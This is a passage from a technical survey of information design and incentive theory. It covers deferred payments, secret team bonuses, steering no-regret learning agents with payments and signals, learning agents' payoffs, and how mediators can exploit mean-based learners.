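All of this assumes that the sender can commit to a signalling policy. Geffner shows that, with one agent, it can be enough to commit publicly to a lottery over payment schemes. The sender privately sees which scheme it has drawn, then gives whatever advice it likes. The scheme determines what the sender will pay for each outcome, so the draw can give the sender a reason to send the message that the best signalling policy would have sent. The sender's highest possible payoff is the same as if it could commit to a signalling policy and pay the agent for obeying. But to enforce the payments, someone must be able to verify the state afterwards.

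### Why payment can wait

A sender that deals with the same agent repeatedly can also reward it by promising better information later. Luo's main theorem is that some optimal contract makes payments only after the sender has committed to reveal the state in every later round. This holds when the sender can commit to all its future signals and payments and can see what the agent does. The state may change from round to round, as long as the probability of each state depends only on the previous state.

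Suppose an agent faces a new investment project each round and can count on the other agent to invest. The sender could get it to invest in three projects without knowing their states by paying it 0.2 each time, or 0.6 in all. Alternatively, the sender could pay nothing for the first two, then reveal the state of the third and pay 1 if that project is bad. The expected payment is again 0.6. Under this second plan, the agent expects to lose 0.2 in each of the first two rounds and gain 0.4 in the third, so it breaks even, as it does under the first plan (ignoring any preference for earlier money). The sender can also avoid paying the 1 by letting the agent skip the third project if it is bad, and will prefer to do so if an investment is worth less than 1 to the sender.

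The general argument is similar. Instead of paying the agent for what it does today, the sender can promise to reveal more in a later round. The agent values this because it can then choose better, though it may choose something the sender dislikes. In that case, the sender can pay the agent to stick to the original action, and the payment only has to match what the agent would have gained by switching. The sender then gets the same actions as before and spends no more than if it had paid at once. It does better if it would sometimes rather let the agent switch. The sender can therefore keep postponing payments until it has no more information to promise.

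Without payments, rewarding an agent with more information can hurt the sender badly, because the agent may use it for a small gain that causes the sender a large loss. The theorem therefore can't be explained by saying that giving information is harmless to the sender. The ability to pay later limits the loss.

The theorem does not rule out other contracts that pay earlier and are just as good. Luo shows that if the state is drawn afresh each round, every optimal contract begins with informational rewards if and only if two conditions hold: information is initially a cheaper reward than money, and every optimal contract sometimes has the agent act against its immediate interest.

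The manager's problem meets these conditions, and repetition can remove the need for payment. Luo proves that a sender facing a very patient agent can do at least as well as if its only constraint were that the agent's average payoff be no lower than what the agent could earn without information. That minimum is 0.5 for the employee. If the employee always takes the manager's project when it suits them, and a fifth of the time when it doesn't, their average payoff is 0.5 and the manager gets about 0.83 per round without paying, compared with 0.75 when the two meet only once. An employee who refuses loses the manager's information from then on.

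Luo also works out a contract for a ride-hailing company that wants its drivers to accept every ride, including bad ones. At first, the company reveals only as much about each ride as it would if it dealt with the driver once. After drivers have accepted enough bad rides, the company promotes them, tells them which rides are good and pays them to take the bad ones. Luo likens this to Uber's loyalty programme, in which drivers at higher tiers see more about a trip before accepting it.

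The theorem covers only one agent, and Luo lists the case of several agents playing a coordination game as an open problem. One difficulty is that the value of future information to an agent depends on what the others will do with theirs. Another is that a public report rewards every agent, including one that disobeyed.

### Paying a team for its success

If a mediator can't see what each agent does, it can't pay an agent for obeying or insure it against being the only one to obey. Eyal Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (2004) studies a firm that sees only whether a joint project succeeds, so it can offer its workers only bonuses for success.

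*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example in which two workers have one task each. A worker who makes an effort always completes their task, while one who shirks completes it with a lower probability, here one half. The project succeeds if both tasks get done, so its chance of success is 1 if both work, 0.5 if one works and 0.25 if neither does. Let effort cost each worker 1.

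If the other worker makes an effort, working raises the chance of success by 0.5, so a bonus of 2 makes up for the effort. If the other shirks, working raises it by only 0.25, and the bonus has to be 4. When each worker is offered 2, both working is an equilibrium, but so is both shirking.

If the bonuses are public, the firm needs to offer one worker just over 4, so that they will work whatever the other does, and the other just over 2, for a total of just over 6. Winter concluded that a firm should pay identical workers differently, because equal bonuses large enough to rule out shirking would cost more.

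Halac and colleagues show that the firm can save money by keeping the bonuses private. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide whether to offer worker A 4 or 2, and B knows only that each is equally likely. A works if offered 4. B therefore knows that A will work at least half the time, so B's own work raises the chance of success by at least 0.375 on average. A bonus of 1/0.375, or about 2.67, is enough to make B work. A can infer this, so A also works when offered 2. The average total bonus is 3 + 2.67, or about 5.67.

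The firm can then make A uncertain too. It draws a whole number from 1 to m, gives that number to one worker chosen at random and gives the next number up to the other. Neither worker learns who got the lower number. A worker who receives 1 must be first, and gets a bonus of 4. One who receives m + 1 must be second, and gets 2. Anyone else considers both positions equally likely and gets 2.67. (All these bonuses have to be very slightly higher to make the workers strictly prefer effort.)

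The expected total is about 5.33 + 0.67/m, so it falls towards 5.33 as m grows. The firm can get most of the saving without a long chain of reasoning. It gets half with m = 2, and with m = 10 the total is 5.4.

| What the firm can observe and has to guarantee | Bonuses | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| It sees effort and pays for it directly | just over 1 each | about 2 |
| It sees only success and assumes favourable selection | 2 each | 4 |
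| It sees only success, plans for adverse selection and hides ranks | about 2.67 each | about 5.33 |
| It sees only success, plans for adverse selection and uses public bonuses | 4 and 2 | 6 |

Hiding ranks saves money because the necessary bonus is the cost of effort divided by the increase in the chance of success that a worker expects. A worker who knows their place needs 4 or 2, an average of 3, while one who considers both places equally likely needs only 2.67. In the investment example, hiding the order would save nothing. An agent there needs 0.7 if it is first, 0.2 if it is second and 0.45 if it doesn't know, which is the average of the other two.

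Halac and colleagues prove that the firm does best, in the limit, by telling workers nothing about their rank beyond how it chose the ranking. They also prove that, when contracts are private, the optimal bonuses are unique and identical workers get the same amount. Unequal pay among identical workers therefore results from public contracts in this model.

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) derive the same result in *On the Joint Design of Information and Transfers* from sequential obedience, which requires each agent to be willing to act when it expects only those ahead of it in an imaginary line to act. They treat the bonuses as part of the state. The firm then looks for the smallest total bonus for which some random ordering of the workers leaves nobody worse off by working.

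Finding the smallest payment becomes a problem of dividing up the team's contribution. In the example, two workers together raise the chance of success by 0.75. The firm divides that increase between them, giving each at least the 0.25 that worker could add alone. Each worker's bonus is their cost of effort divided by their share, so if effort costs each worker 1 and they split the increase equally, each has a share of 0.375 and a bonus of 2.67.

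The same calculation works for workers with different costs. If effort costs A 1 and B 2.25, the shares that minimize the total bonus are proportional to the square roots of those costs, which gives A 0.3 and B 0.45. The bonuses are then about 3.33 for A and 5 for B. They total 8.33, compared with 8.5 if the bonuses are public. The firm puts A first 80% of the time. B gets the larger bonus, but A gets more relative to the cost of effort. Once B's cost is at least four times A's, the firm always puts A first and gains nothing from secrecy. Halac and colleagues worked out how bonuses vary with costs for teams whose success depends only on how many members work. Morris and colleagues extend this to teams whose members contribute unequally.

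The firm may also know something about the project that its workers don't. *Asymmetric information allocation to avoid coordination failure* (Moriya and Yamashita, 2018) adds this private information to Winter's model but requires bonuses to be equal and public. As Halac and colleagues describe the result, the firm may then do best by telling some workers more about the project than others. Encouraging news gives a worker a reason to go first, much as a large bonus does.

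Secret bonuses, unlike insurance, stop working if the agents can show each other their contracts. Halac and colleagues prove that when workers can choose to disclose their terms with verifiable evidence, the firm can do no better than with public bonuses, so the total returns to 6. They suggest this is one reason many firms discourage employees from discussing pay.

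## Steering agents that learn over repeated play

Insurance costs the mediator nothing if the agents see at once that investing has become their dominant strategy. Agents that learn from experience take time to discover this, and while they experiment, one of them will sometimes invest alone, and the mediator then has to pay.

A *no-regret learner* is an agent whose average shortfall per round against the best fixed action in hindsight tends to zero. If an agent has earned 10 over 100 rounds and would have earned 15 by investing every time, its regret is 5, or 0.05 per round. Many simple learning rules are no-regret, including multiplicative weights, which makes an action exponentially more likely the more it would have earned so far. Total regret under such rules grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds T, so after a million rounds it is about 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

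### The steering problem

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang and colleagues ask whether a mediator can cheaply steer such agents to a chosen equilibrium. The mediator knows the game and an upper bound on the agents' regret, but not their learning rules. In each round, it sets what it will pay each agent for each combination of actions before the agents act. The payments cannot be negative, and payoffs in the game lie between 0 and 1.

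Steering succeeds if the average realised payment per round and the *directness gap* both tend to zero as T grows. The directness gap measures how far the agents' average play is from the target. It is the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between how often each outcome occurred and how often it should have occurred. When the target is a single combination of actions, the gap is twice the share of rounds in which the agents did something else, so a gap of 0.1 means that they hit the target in 95% of rounds.

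With no limit on payments, the mediator could buy any outcome, but a fixed total budget is not enough. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two agents that can settle on either of two equilibria, where the mediator wants the better one. The agents play the worse one whenever it remains an equilibrium under the mediator's offers. To prevent this, the mediator has to offer more than 1/2 for some combination of actions, and the agents respond with a combination that collects the money. A budget of B runs out after at most 2B such rounds, and the agents then play the worse equilibrium forever. Any mistakes they made in those rounds don't affect their average regret in the long run, because there are at most 2B such rounds.

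Total payments must therefore keep growing, though they can grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

### A small bonus and insurance

Suppose that in each round the agents play a one-shot game, where they all act at once, and the target is a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises). The mediator pays each agent that plays its part a bonus α, plus 1 if at least one other agent does not play its part.

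Like the insured investors, each agent then does better by playing its part, whatever the others do. Here the gain is at least α. Insurance of 1 is enough because payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Let R bound each agent's regret over T rounds. Zhang and colleagues measure regret relative to the largest payoff an agent could get, which is at most 3 here once payments are included. The actual shortfall is therefore at most 3R, and their theorem allows for 4R. Each deviation costs an agent at least α, so it deviates at most 4R/α times. With n agents, somebody deviates in at most 4nR/α rounds. Writing ε for 4nR/T, this gives

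directness gap ≤ 2ε/α,

average payment to each agent ≤ α + ε/α.

A larger bonus reduces the number of deviations but costs more when the agents obey. Setting α to √ε makes both bounds at most 2√ε. If R is √T, both shrink as T^(−1/4). The bounds for two agents are as follows.

| Rounds | Bonus | Bound on gap and average payment | Agents hit the target in at least | Total payment to each agent, at most |
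|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.09 | 0.18 | 91% of rounds | about 180,000 |
| 100 million | 0.03 | 0.06 | 97% of rounds | about 5.7 million |

Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. A million rounds would take about 19,000 years for two fund managers that face a new project every week, but less than 12 days for two programs that interact once a second. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, and real learners may do much better.

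### Targets that need advice

The proof covers only pure equilibria. For other targets, payments alone may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues show this with two agents that get 1 each if they choose the same action and −1 each if they choose different ones. The mediator wants the equilibrium that is worst for the agents, in which each chooses by tossing a coin and gets 0 on average.

The agents, however, can play a pure equilibrium whenever there is one. If they match, the mediator has failed. To make a mismatch an equilibrium, it must pay each agent at least 2 every time they mismatch. It could also try to leave the agents with no pure equilibrium, but this requires offering more than 2 for each kind of mismatch, and agents that randomise will keep collecting these payments. The agents never have regret, because they play an equilibrium in every round.

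The problem disappears if the mediator can give advice. It tosses the coins itself and privately tells each agent what to do. The target is now the pure combination "both follow the advice", and a bonus with insurance works as before. In the same way, the mediator can steer no-regret learners to any Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) with payments that vanish on average, because following the advice is again an equilibrium. The agents' regret must now be small compared with every fixed way of responding to advice, such as staying out whenever the mediator says "invest".

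In the investment example, the policy that aims for 80% joint investment needs a bonus α as well as the insurance of 0.5. Suppose each agent's regret after each recommendation is at most √T over T rounds. An agent then disobeys "invest" at most √T/α times, and its average payment is at most 0.8α + 0.5/(α√T). For a million rounds, the bonus that minimizes this bound is 0.025, which limits the average payment to 0.04.

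The cautious policy, whose target is 76%, needs only the insurance. Disobeying "invest" lowers an agent's payoff by about 0.05, so an agent does this at most 19,000 times in a million rounds. Because every act of disobedience now carries a fixed loss, the bounds shrink as T^(−1/2) instead of T^(−1/4).

| Policy | Rounds | Both invest in at least | Average payment to each agent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
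| Aim for 80%, bonus and insurance | 1 million | 72% | 0.04 |
| Aim for 76%, insurance only | 1 million | 72% | 0.01 |
| Aim for 80%, bonus and insurance | 100 million | 77% | 0.013 |
| Aim for 76%, insurance only | 100 million | 76% | 0.001 |

These figures ignore chance variation in how often projects are good. Over a million rounds, the cautious policy guarantees as much investment as the other for about a quarter of the payment.

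### When the mediator sees only what happened

In a sequential game, agents act in turn, and earlier moves determine which decisions they face. The rate of T^(−1/4) would still hold if the mediator could see each agent's full plan, including what it would have done at points that play never reached. Usually the mediator sees only the moves actually made. Zhang and colleagues prove that no single cap on individual payments is then high enough to steer the agents in every game.

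Their example is a version of the stag hunt, a game in which hunting stag is best if everyone does it and hunting hare is the safe choice. Each of n agents picks stag or hare without knowing which of two situations it is in. In the first, which happens to each agent with probability 1/(n + 1), it acts alone and gets 1/2 for hare and 0 for stag. In the second, which has the remaining probability of 1/(n + 1), all the agents choose in turn, starting with a random one. Everyone gets 1 if all choose stag, but the first agent to choose hare ends the round with 0 for everyone.

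Suppose the agents have settled on hare, and the mediator wants to tempt one of them to switch to stag. If it pays the agent for choosing stag when acting alone, it will have to keep paying, because the agents will act alone just as often once they all hunt stag. The only other useful payment is for choosing stag when the agent moves first in the group and the next agent chooses hare. This costs nothing once everyone hunts stag. However, an agent moves first in the group with probability only 1/(n(n + 1)), while by switching it gives up 1/2 with probability 1/(n + 1). The payment therefore has to exceed n/2, which with 100 agents is 50 times the largest payoff in the game.

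The cap must therefore grow with the size of the game. In Zhang and colleagues' method, it also grows with the number of rounds, T, although they do not prove that this is necessary in any one game. If all the agents obey, the mediator pays each of them a small bonus. If any agent disobeys, it pays a large sum to each agent that obeyed. With regret of √T, the large sum grows as T^(1/8), average payments shrink as T^(−1/8) and the directness gap shrinks as T^(−1/4).

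The guarantee on payments takes a very long time to become useful. In a game with ten possible endings, the bound on the average payment stays above 0.1 for more than 10^19 rounds. Results were much better in experiments on small games, including versions of poker and Battleship, where a fixed payment cap of 8 or less was usually enough to bring the learners exactly to the target.

### Learning the payoffs by paying

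So far the mediator has known every agent's payoffs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* how it can learn them from how agents respond to payments. It can learn only the differences between the payoffs of an agent's own actions, because adding the same amount to all of them would not change what the agent does. The obedience inequalities depend only on those differences.

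Raising the payment for an action until the agent switches to it can fail because a no-regret learner responds to its whole history. An agent that has earned 1,000 more than its best fixed action would have could ignore a new payment for about 1,000 rounds and still have no regret.

With a single agent, Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead keep the sum of the offers for all the actions fixed. After each round, the mediator lowers the offer for the action the agent took and raises the others. An action the agent favours becomes less attractive until the agent has no reason to favour it, so on average the offers cancel out the differences in payoffs. Suppose an agent loses 0.2 by investing and gets 0 by staying out, and the two offers average 1. The offers will settle around 1.1 for investing and 0.9 for staying out, and the mediator learns the payoff difference of 0.2 from the gap between them.

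This is expensive while it lasts, since the mediator pays about 1 in every round. With several agents, it must also keep the others' actions fixed while it studies one agent, which it does by telling each of the others which action to take and paying 2 for obeying. It repeats this for every combination of their actions. The number of rounds needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε² and as a power of the number of action combinations. No method can avoid the 1/ε², because agents whose average regret is above 2ε could behave as if their payoffs were slightly different, and the mediator could not tell.

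Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) return to the obvious method in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* and make it work by giving the agents a fresh start for each test. The mediator labels every round with a *context*, and each agent keeps a separate memory for each one.

Suppose the mediator wants to know how much an agent loses by investing, and knows only that the loss is between 0 and 1. It offers 0.25 for investing in one context and 0.75 in another. If the true loss is 0.2, the agent soon invests almost every time at 0.75, so the mediator can rule out losses much above that. At 0.25, investing is better by only 0.05, so the agent may not settle on it before the test ends. The mediator treats a test as conclusive if the agent invests in at least three-quarters of the rounds or at most one-quarter. Because the true loss cannot be close to both offers, at least one of the two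 tests is conclusive. The mediator then narrows the range and repeats the tests.

With two agents, each with regret in each context of at most the square root of the number of rounds played in that context, the first test lasts 9,216 rounds. Once the range has narrowed to 0.1, a test lasts 921,600 rounds. The total number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of action combinations, while under the earlier method it could grow as fast as the cube of that number.

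The guarantee assumes that agents update what they have learned in one context only in rounds with the same label. It would no longer hold if an agent applied lessons from one test to the next. Yorulmaz and Başar list weakening this assumption as an open problem.

They also combine learning with steering in sequential games, where the mediator sees only the path of play and does not know in advance which equilibrium is best for it. Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left this case open. The mediator spends about T^(3/4) of its T rounds on tests, which is about 32,000 rounds in a million. It steers in the other rounds, using its latest estimates to improve its recommendations. The directness gap and the mediator's shortfall from its best equilibrium both shrink as T^(−1/4), and average payments shrink as T^(−1/8), apart from logarithmic factors. With two agents and a million rounds, the bonus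 is 0.18 and the most the mediator might owe an obedient agent in a steering round is about 90 times the largest payoff. The method also has to cover every combination of the agents' complete plans, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

Yorulmaz and Başar tested this on a two-agent stag hunt and on Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker. In the stag hunt, each agent gets 1 if both choose stag and 0.6 if both choose hare. If they choose differently, the one that chose hare gets 0.7 and the other gets 0. Over 20 runs, the agents learned almost at once to follow the mediator's recommendations, but the recommendations started close to random and took much longer to settle on stag. In ten runs of Kuhn poker, the directness gap, the mediator's shortfall and the average payment all fluctuated at first, then fell over the first 50,000 steering rounds.

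The stag hunt is an easy case, as the paper acknowledges, because the best outcome is already an equilibrium and an agent would lose 0.3 by leaving it. The reported averages also cover only the steering rounds, so they leave out what the mediator paid during the tests.

### Targets that are not equilibria

In all these results the target is an equilibrium. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) lets the mediator target any combination of actions. It studies two agents that can each invest or stay out, and a mediator that sends both the same signal about the state. The payoffs differ from those in the example used so far. An agent that invests alone gets z ≥ 0 in either state. If both invest, each gets z + y_G in the good state, where y_G > 0, and z + y_B in the bad state, where y_B < 0.

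The table below is the paper's summary of what a mediator can achieve, restated in this report's terms. A *standing payment* is one whose average per round does not shrink to zero, and "not always" means that a counterexample exists.

| What the mediator uses | Target is dominant in every state | Target is a pure Nash equilibrium, no hidden state | Target is a BCE | Target is any combination of actions |
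|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Yes | – | Not always | Not always |
| Vanishing payments only | Yes | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Information and vanishing payments | Yes | – | Yes | Not always |
| Standing payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The new results are in the last column. One theorem is that there is a game in which information alone cannot steer the agents to the target. The target in the proof is "both always invest", which information alone cannot achieve because, as in the investment example, an agent's expected payoff from it may be negative.

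By the other theorem, there is a game in which information and vanishing payments together are not enough to steer the agents to the target. The printed proof is hard to follow. It rules out most payment schemes in a few lines, then works through one in which the mediator pays only when the agents choose different actions. A shorter argument covers every scheme. Suppose that when the agents play the target, one of them loses g per round on average, before payments. That agent could get at least 0 by always staying out, so if it has no regret, its payments must average at least g per round in the long run.

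Both theorems are therefore correct, but they prove only that such games exist. Yorulmaz and colleagues claim more when they write that they have shown constant payments to be necessary "in all games". Constant payments are not necessary if investing together is worth at least 0 at the prior, because the target is then an equilibrium and a vanishing bonus is enough.

The condition on the proposed payment also needs correcting. The payment M is meant to make investing worthwhile in both states, and the printed condition is M > z + y_B. In the case that matters, z + y_B is negative, so a payment of zero would satisfy this condition. The condition is used to establish that M + z + y_B is positive, so it should be M > −(z + y_B).

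Even with the right sign, this payment is more than the mediator has to pay. It covers an agent's full loss in the bad state, although the agent does not know the state when it acts. In the example with a prior of 0.4, the mediator would pay each agent more than 1 each round under this rule, instead of 0.2.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also propose a signalling stage before repeated play begins. The mediator commits to a signalling policy, and the agents jointly work out the behaviour that is best for them in a single round. They then use that behaviour as the starting point for learning, instead of choosing actions at random, and have less to learn if it already favours the target.

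The claimed speed-up is a constant factor, so the directness gap still shrinks as T^(−1/2). For two actions and 95% confidence, the bound on regret after a given signal falls by about 41% if the agents start with a 99% chance of taking the right action instead of 50%. This gain requires the agents to be able to solve the one-round game together before they start, which is a strong assumption for agents that otherwise learn by trial and error.

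In two experiments with 50 runs each, agents that started this way converged faster. But neither experiment tested persuasion or the need for payment. The signals had the same probabilities in both states, so they carried no information, and the faster convergence came from the starting point. Investing was also the better choice even without payment. In the first experiment, it was profitable in both states. In the second, it was worth about 0.10 on average if the other agent invested and 0.20 if the other agent did not. The mediator still used payments of 0.24 and 0.60.

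### The part of the payment that never stops

If agents have no regret after each recommendation, a standing payment must average at least the price of the target over the long run, and it need not average more. None of these papers states the result in this form, but it follows from the price formula and the steering proof.

To see that the price is enough, suppose the mediator pays the price of the target plus bonuses and insurance, as it would to guarantee the target in a single round. With a bonus of α, following a recommendation is better than any alternative by at least α. If an agent's regret after each recommendation is at most R, it disobeys that recommendation at most R/α times. The average payment over T rounds is then at most the price, plus α for each agent, plus an insurance cost proportional to R/(αT). If R is √T and α shrinks as T^(−1/4), the bonus and insurance terms both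 tend to zero as T grows.

For the other direction, suppose the agents' play approaches the target. Take one agent and one recommendation, and imagine that the agent had switched to some other action b every time it heard that recommendation. Its regret is at most R, so what it got in the game plus what the mediator paid it must be at least what b would have earned, less R. The mediator cannot charge for b. Dividing by T gives

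average payment for following ≥ average gain in the game from switching to b − R/T.

This holds for every b, and R/T tends to zero. Taking the largest gain for each recommendation and adding these up over recommendations and agents gives the price. (If an agent varies its action after the same signal, this half of the argument needs a stronger condition, that the agent has no regret about any action it takes.)

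When the target is for both agents to invest in every round, the price is 0.4. With regret of √T and the best bonus, the total payment divides as follows.

| Rounds | Standing payments to both agents, at most | Bonuses and insurance, at most | Both invest in at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 400,000 | 89,000 | 91% of rounds |
| 100 million | 40 million | 2.8 million | 97% of rounds |

The cost of learning keeps rising, but it becomes a smaller part of the total. For a BCE the first column would be zero.

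Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove a closely related result for games without a hidden state. Their mediator chooses the target itself, to maximise the outcome's value to it minus its payments. It can find the best combination of recommendations and payments with a linear program, in which the payments to each agent must again cover that agent's weighted gains from disobeying. Against some no-regret learners, even a mediator that knows all the payoffs cannot beat this optimum in the long run. A mediator that starts out knowing none of the payoffs can learn them first and then steer, which brings it within a gap of the optimum that shrinks as T^(−1/4). It has to add a little to each payment to allow for errors in its estimates.

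Widmer, Huang and He (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* for very large populations of agents with unknown payoffs. They compare their mediator's spending with that of a baseline scheme that keeps the target an equilibrium. The excess over the baseline grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average excess per round approaches zero.

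To pay no more than the price, the mediator may have to make payments depend on its recommendations as well as the agents' actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give an example with two agents that each choose X or Y. The first gets 1 if their choices differ, the second gets 1 if they match, and the loser gets 0. The mediator wants the agents never to both choose X, so it recommends each of the other three combinations a third of the time.

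When the second agent hears X, it knows that the first has heard Y, so it would gain 1 by switching to Y. No other recommendation gives either agent a reason to disobey, so the price is 1/3. The mediator can achieve this by paying the second agent 1 for choosing X when told to. If it paid for the same actions regardless of its recommendation, the second agent would also choose X after hearing Y, since it would either match the first agent or collect the payment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme that bases payments on actions alone can avoid the bad outcome for as little as 1/3 per round.

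## How learning agents read signals

In the theory of persuasion, an agent that hears "invest" works out the chance of a good project from the prior and the mediator's policy. A no-regret learner doesn't need to know the prior or the policy. It tries both actions, tracks what each earns, and eventually learns whether the recommendation is worth following. Whether it behaves as the theory predicts depends on which alternatives it measures its regret against.

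### Three kinds of regret

An agent's *external regret* is how much less it earned than it would have by always playing the best single action. If all the agents are no-regret learners, so that their external regret vanishes on average, their average play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*, in which no agent would gain by ignoring the mediator's advice and always playing one action. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, calls this kind of equilibrium unnatural because an agent that has heard its recommendation must follow it even if another action is better.

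An agent can have no external regret without using signals. Suppose the mediator announces in every round whether the project is good. In any equilibrium, both agents then invest in every good project. But an agent that ignores the announcements compares only average payoffs. Always investing would lose at least 0.2 per round on average, and staying out earns 0, so the agent always stays out. It has no external regret, although it passes up at least 0.5 on every good project.

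Small payments don't influence such an agent either. Under the 80% policy, with insurance of 0.5 and a bonus α for following "invest", investing in every round earns 0.8α − 0.3 on average if the other agent stays out. This is a loss when α is below 0.375, because the agent would also invest when told not to and gets no bonus in those rounds.

*Contextual regret* is how much more the agent would have earned by following the best rule that assigns one action to each signal. The agent above has contextual regret of at least 0.2 per round, since 40% of projects are good. It could remove this regret by running a separate copy of its learning rule for each signal. Yorulmaz and colleagues show that when agents do this with public signals, their play after each signal approaches the coarse correlated equilibria of the game given that signal. The steering theorems also require contextual regret to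 vanish.

An agent has *swap regret* if it would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another every time it took that action, as in "every time I stayed out, I should have invested". In games without a hidden state, agents with no swap regret approach a correlated equilibrium. With a hidden state, having no swap regret means satisfying the obedience inequality with frequencies of play in place of probabilities, so the agents' average play approaches the set of Bayes correlated equilibria (BCE). They are sure to make full use of the signals only if they have no swap regret after each signal separately.

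If an agent has only two actions and no external regret, it also has no swap regret. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a short proof. Besides always playing one of the two actions, the only alternative is to replace each action with the other every time, and the regret for that is the sum of the regrets for the two fixed actions.

### What a steady policy achieves

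Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, bound the payoff a mediator can get from one learning agent that has no private information. Let U* be the mediator's payoff from its best policy when the agent knows that policy and responds optimally. In the bounds below for T rounds, R is the agent's regret of the kind named in each entry, and c is a constant that depends on the game and differs between entries.

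| The agent's regret | The mediator can secure at least | The mediator can get at most |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual regret R | U* − c√(R/T) | sometimes far more than U* |
| Contextual swap regret R | U* − c√(R/T) | U* + cR/T |

The mediator can secure the lower bound by using one policy throughout, and it only has to know a bound on the agent's regret. It doesn't need to commit to the policy, because the agent responds to its record of past rounds rather than to an announcement. If the agent also has no swap regret, the mediator has little to gain by changing the policy later.

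The square root comes from a trade-off that the investment example shows well. Suppose one agent is learning and the other always invests when told to. If the mediator aims for investment with probability 0.8 − m, following "invest" earns the learner m per round on average. With average regret of δ = R/T, the learner can ignore at most a share δ/m of these recommendations, so it invests with probability at least

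(0.8 − m)(1 − δ/m).

A larger m reduces investment somewhat but makes the learner more reliable. The best choice is m = √(0.8δ), which guarantees 0.8 − 2√(0.8δ) + δ. Lin and Chen analyse the same problem with a general prior and get the same limit for this case. The numbers below are for a learner with regret √T.

| Rounds | Average regret | Best target | Guaranteed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
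| 10,000 | 0.01 | 71% | 63% |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 77% | 74% |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 79% | 78% |

The learner's regret lets a mediator using information alone exceed the 80% limit by at most δ, even if the mediator keeps changing its policy.

Several learners are harder to predict than one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which a player facing two learners gets less than it would by announcing its strategy and letting them play a Nash equilibrium. The paper also proves that the player can still secure what it would get if the learners responded with a correlated equilibrium.

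### Exploiting agents that follow past averages

A learning rule is *mean-based* if it almost never takes an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. Many common rules, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based. A mean-based agent reacts slowly when the meaning of a signal changes, because payoffs from earlier rounds still count toward the totals.

Suppose the mediator recommends only good projects for the first third of the rounds and every project after that. In the first phase, each agent earns 0.4 per round by following "invest". In the second it loses 0.2 per round, and a Bayesian agent that knew the plan would stop investing when this phase began. The learning agents keep investing because their total payoff from following "invest" stays positive until the end. They invest in 40% of the projects in the first phase and all of them in the second,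 an average of 80%.

With two actions, then, the mediator gets no more than it could with a fixed policy, but with three it can get much more. Lin and Chen give an example with two equally likely states, A and B. In each cell below, the agent's payoff comes first and the mediator's second.

| The agent's action | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on A | tiny gain, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bet on B | −1, 0 | 1, 0 |
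| Stay out | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

(Their printed table gives the mediator −2 if the agent bets on B in state A. That would cancel the mediator's gain, and their calculation uses 0, as here.)

The mediator wants the agent to stay out in state B. An agent that understands the signals bets on B whenever it thinks B is the more likely state, so no fixed policy earns the mediator more than 0.

Against a mean-based agent, the mediator sends signal 1 in state A and signal 2 in state B for half the rounds, then swaps them. The agent first learns to bet on A after signal 1, but its total gain from doing so is tiny and soon disappears after the swap, when signal 1 means B. Betting on B after signal 1 would have lost a lot in the first half, and gains in the second half make up for that loss only at the very end. The agent therefore stays out after signal 1, and the mediator collects 2 each time. After signal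 2, the agent keeps betting on B because its earlier winnings outweigh its new losses.

The mediator averages about 0.5 per round and the agent about 0, although the agent could have earned about 0.5 by reading the signals correctly. The agent has almost no regret about any fixed action after either signal, but it has large swap regret because it should have bet on B nearly every time it stayed out. Deng and colleagues had earlier found a similar game without signals, in which a player gets 1 per round instead of 0 by switching its action halfway through.

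This line of work began with auctions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a buyer who values an item at 1/4 in half the rounds, at 1/2 in a quarter of them and at 1 in the rest. The best fixed price earns the seller T/4 over T rounds. If the seller instead gives the item away in the first half of the rounds and charges 1 in the second, it earns T/3. This works because the buyer learns separately for each value. When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer's past surplus lasts until the end, so it keeps paying twice what the item is worth. When the item is worth 1/4, the surplus runs out after another T/6 rounds and the buyer stops buying. A more elaborate version earns almost T/2, which is the item's full value to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends full extraction to several mean-based buyers.

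When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer would have done better to copy what it did when the item was worth 1/4. Braverman and colleagues construct a learning rule that leaves the buyer with no regret about such imitation, and prove that the seller can then earn no more than it would by charging the best fixed price. Avoiding ordinary swap regret doesn't always protect agents with private information well enough. Fujii's stronger version also compares an agent's payoff with what the agent could have earned by misreporting its information to the mediator and then changing the recommended action.

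A mediator that doesn't know the game may still prefer agents that are harder to exploit, such as learners with no swap regret. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds needed to find the best strategy to commit to is polynomial in the number of actions against any such learner, but exponential against mean-based learners.

### Each signal has to be learned separately

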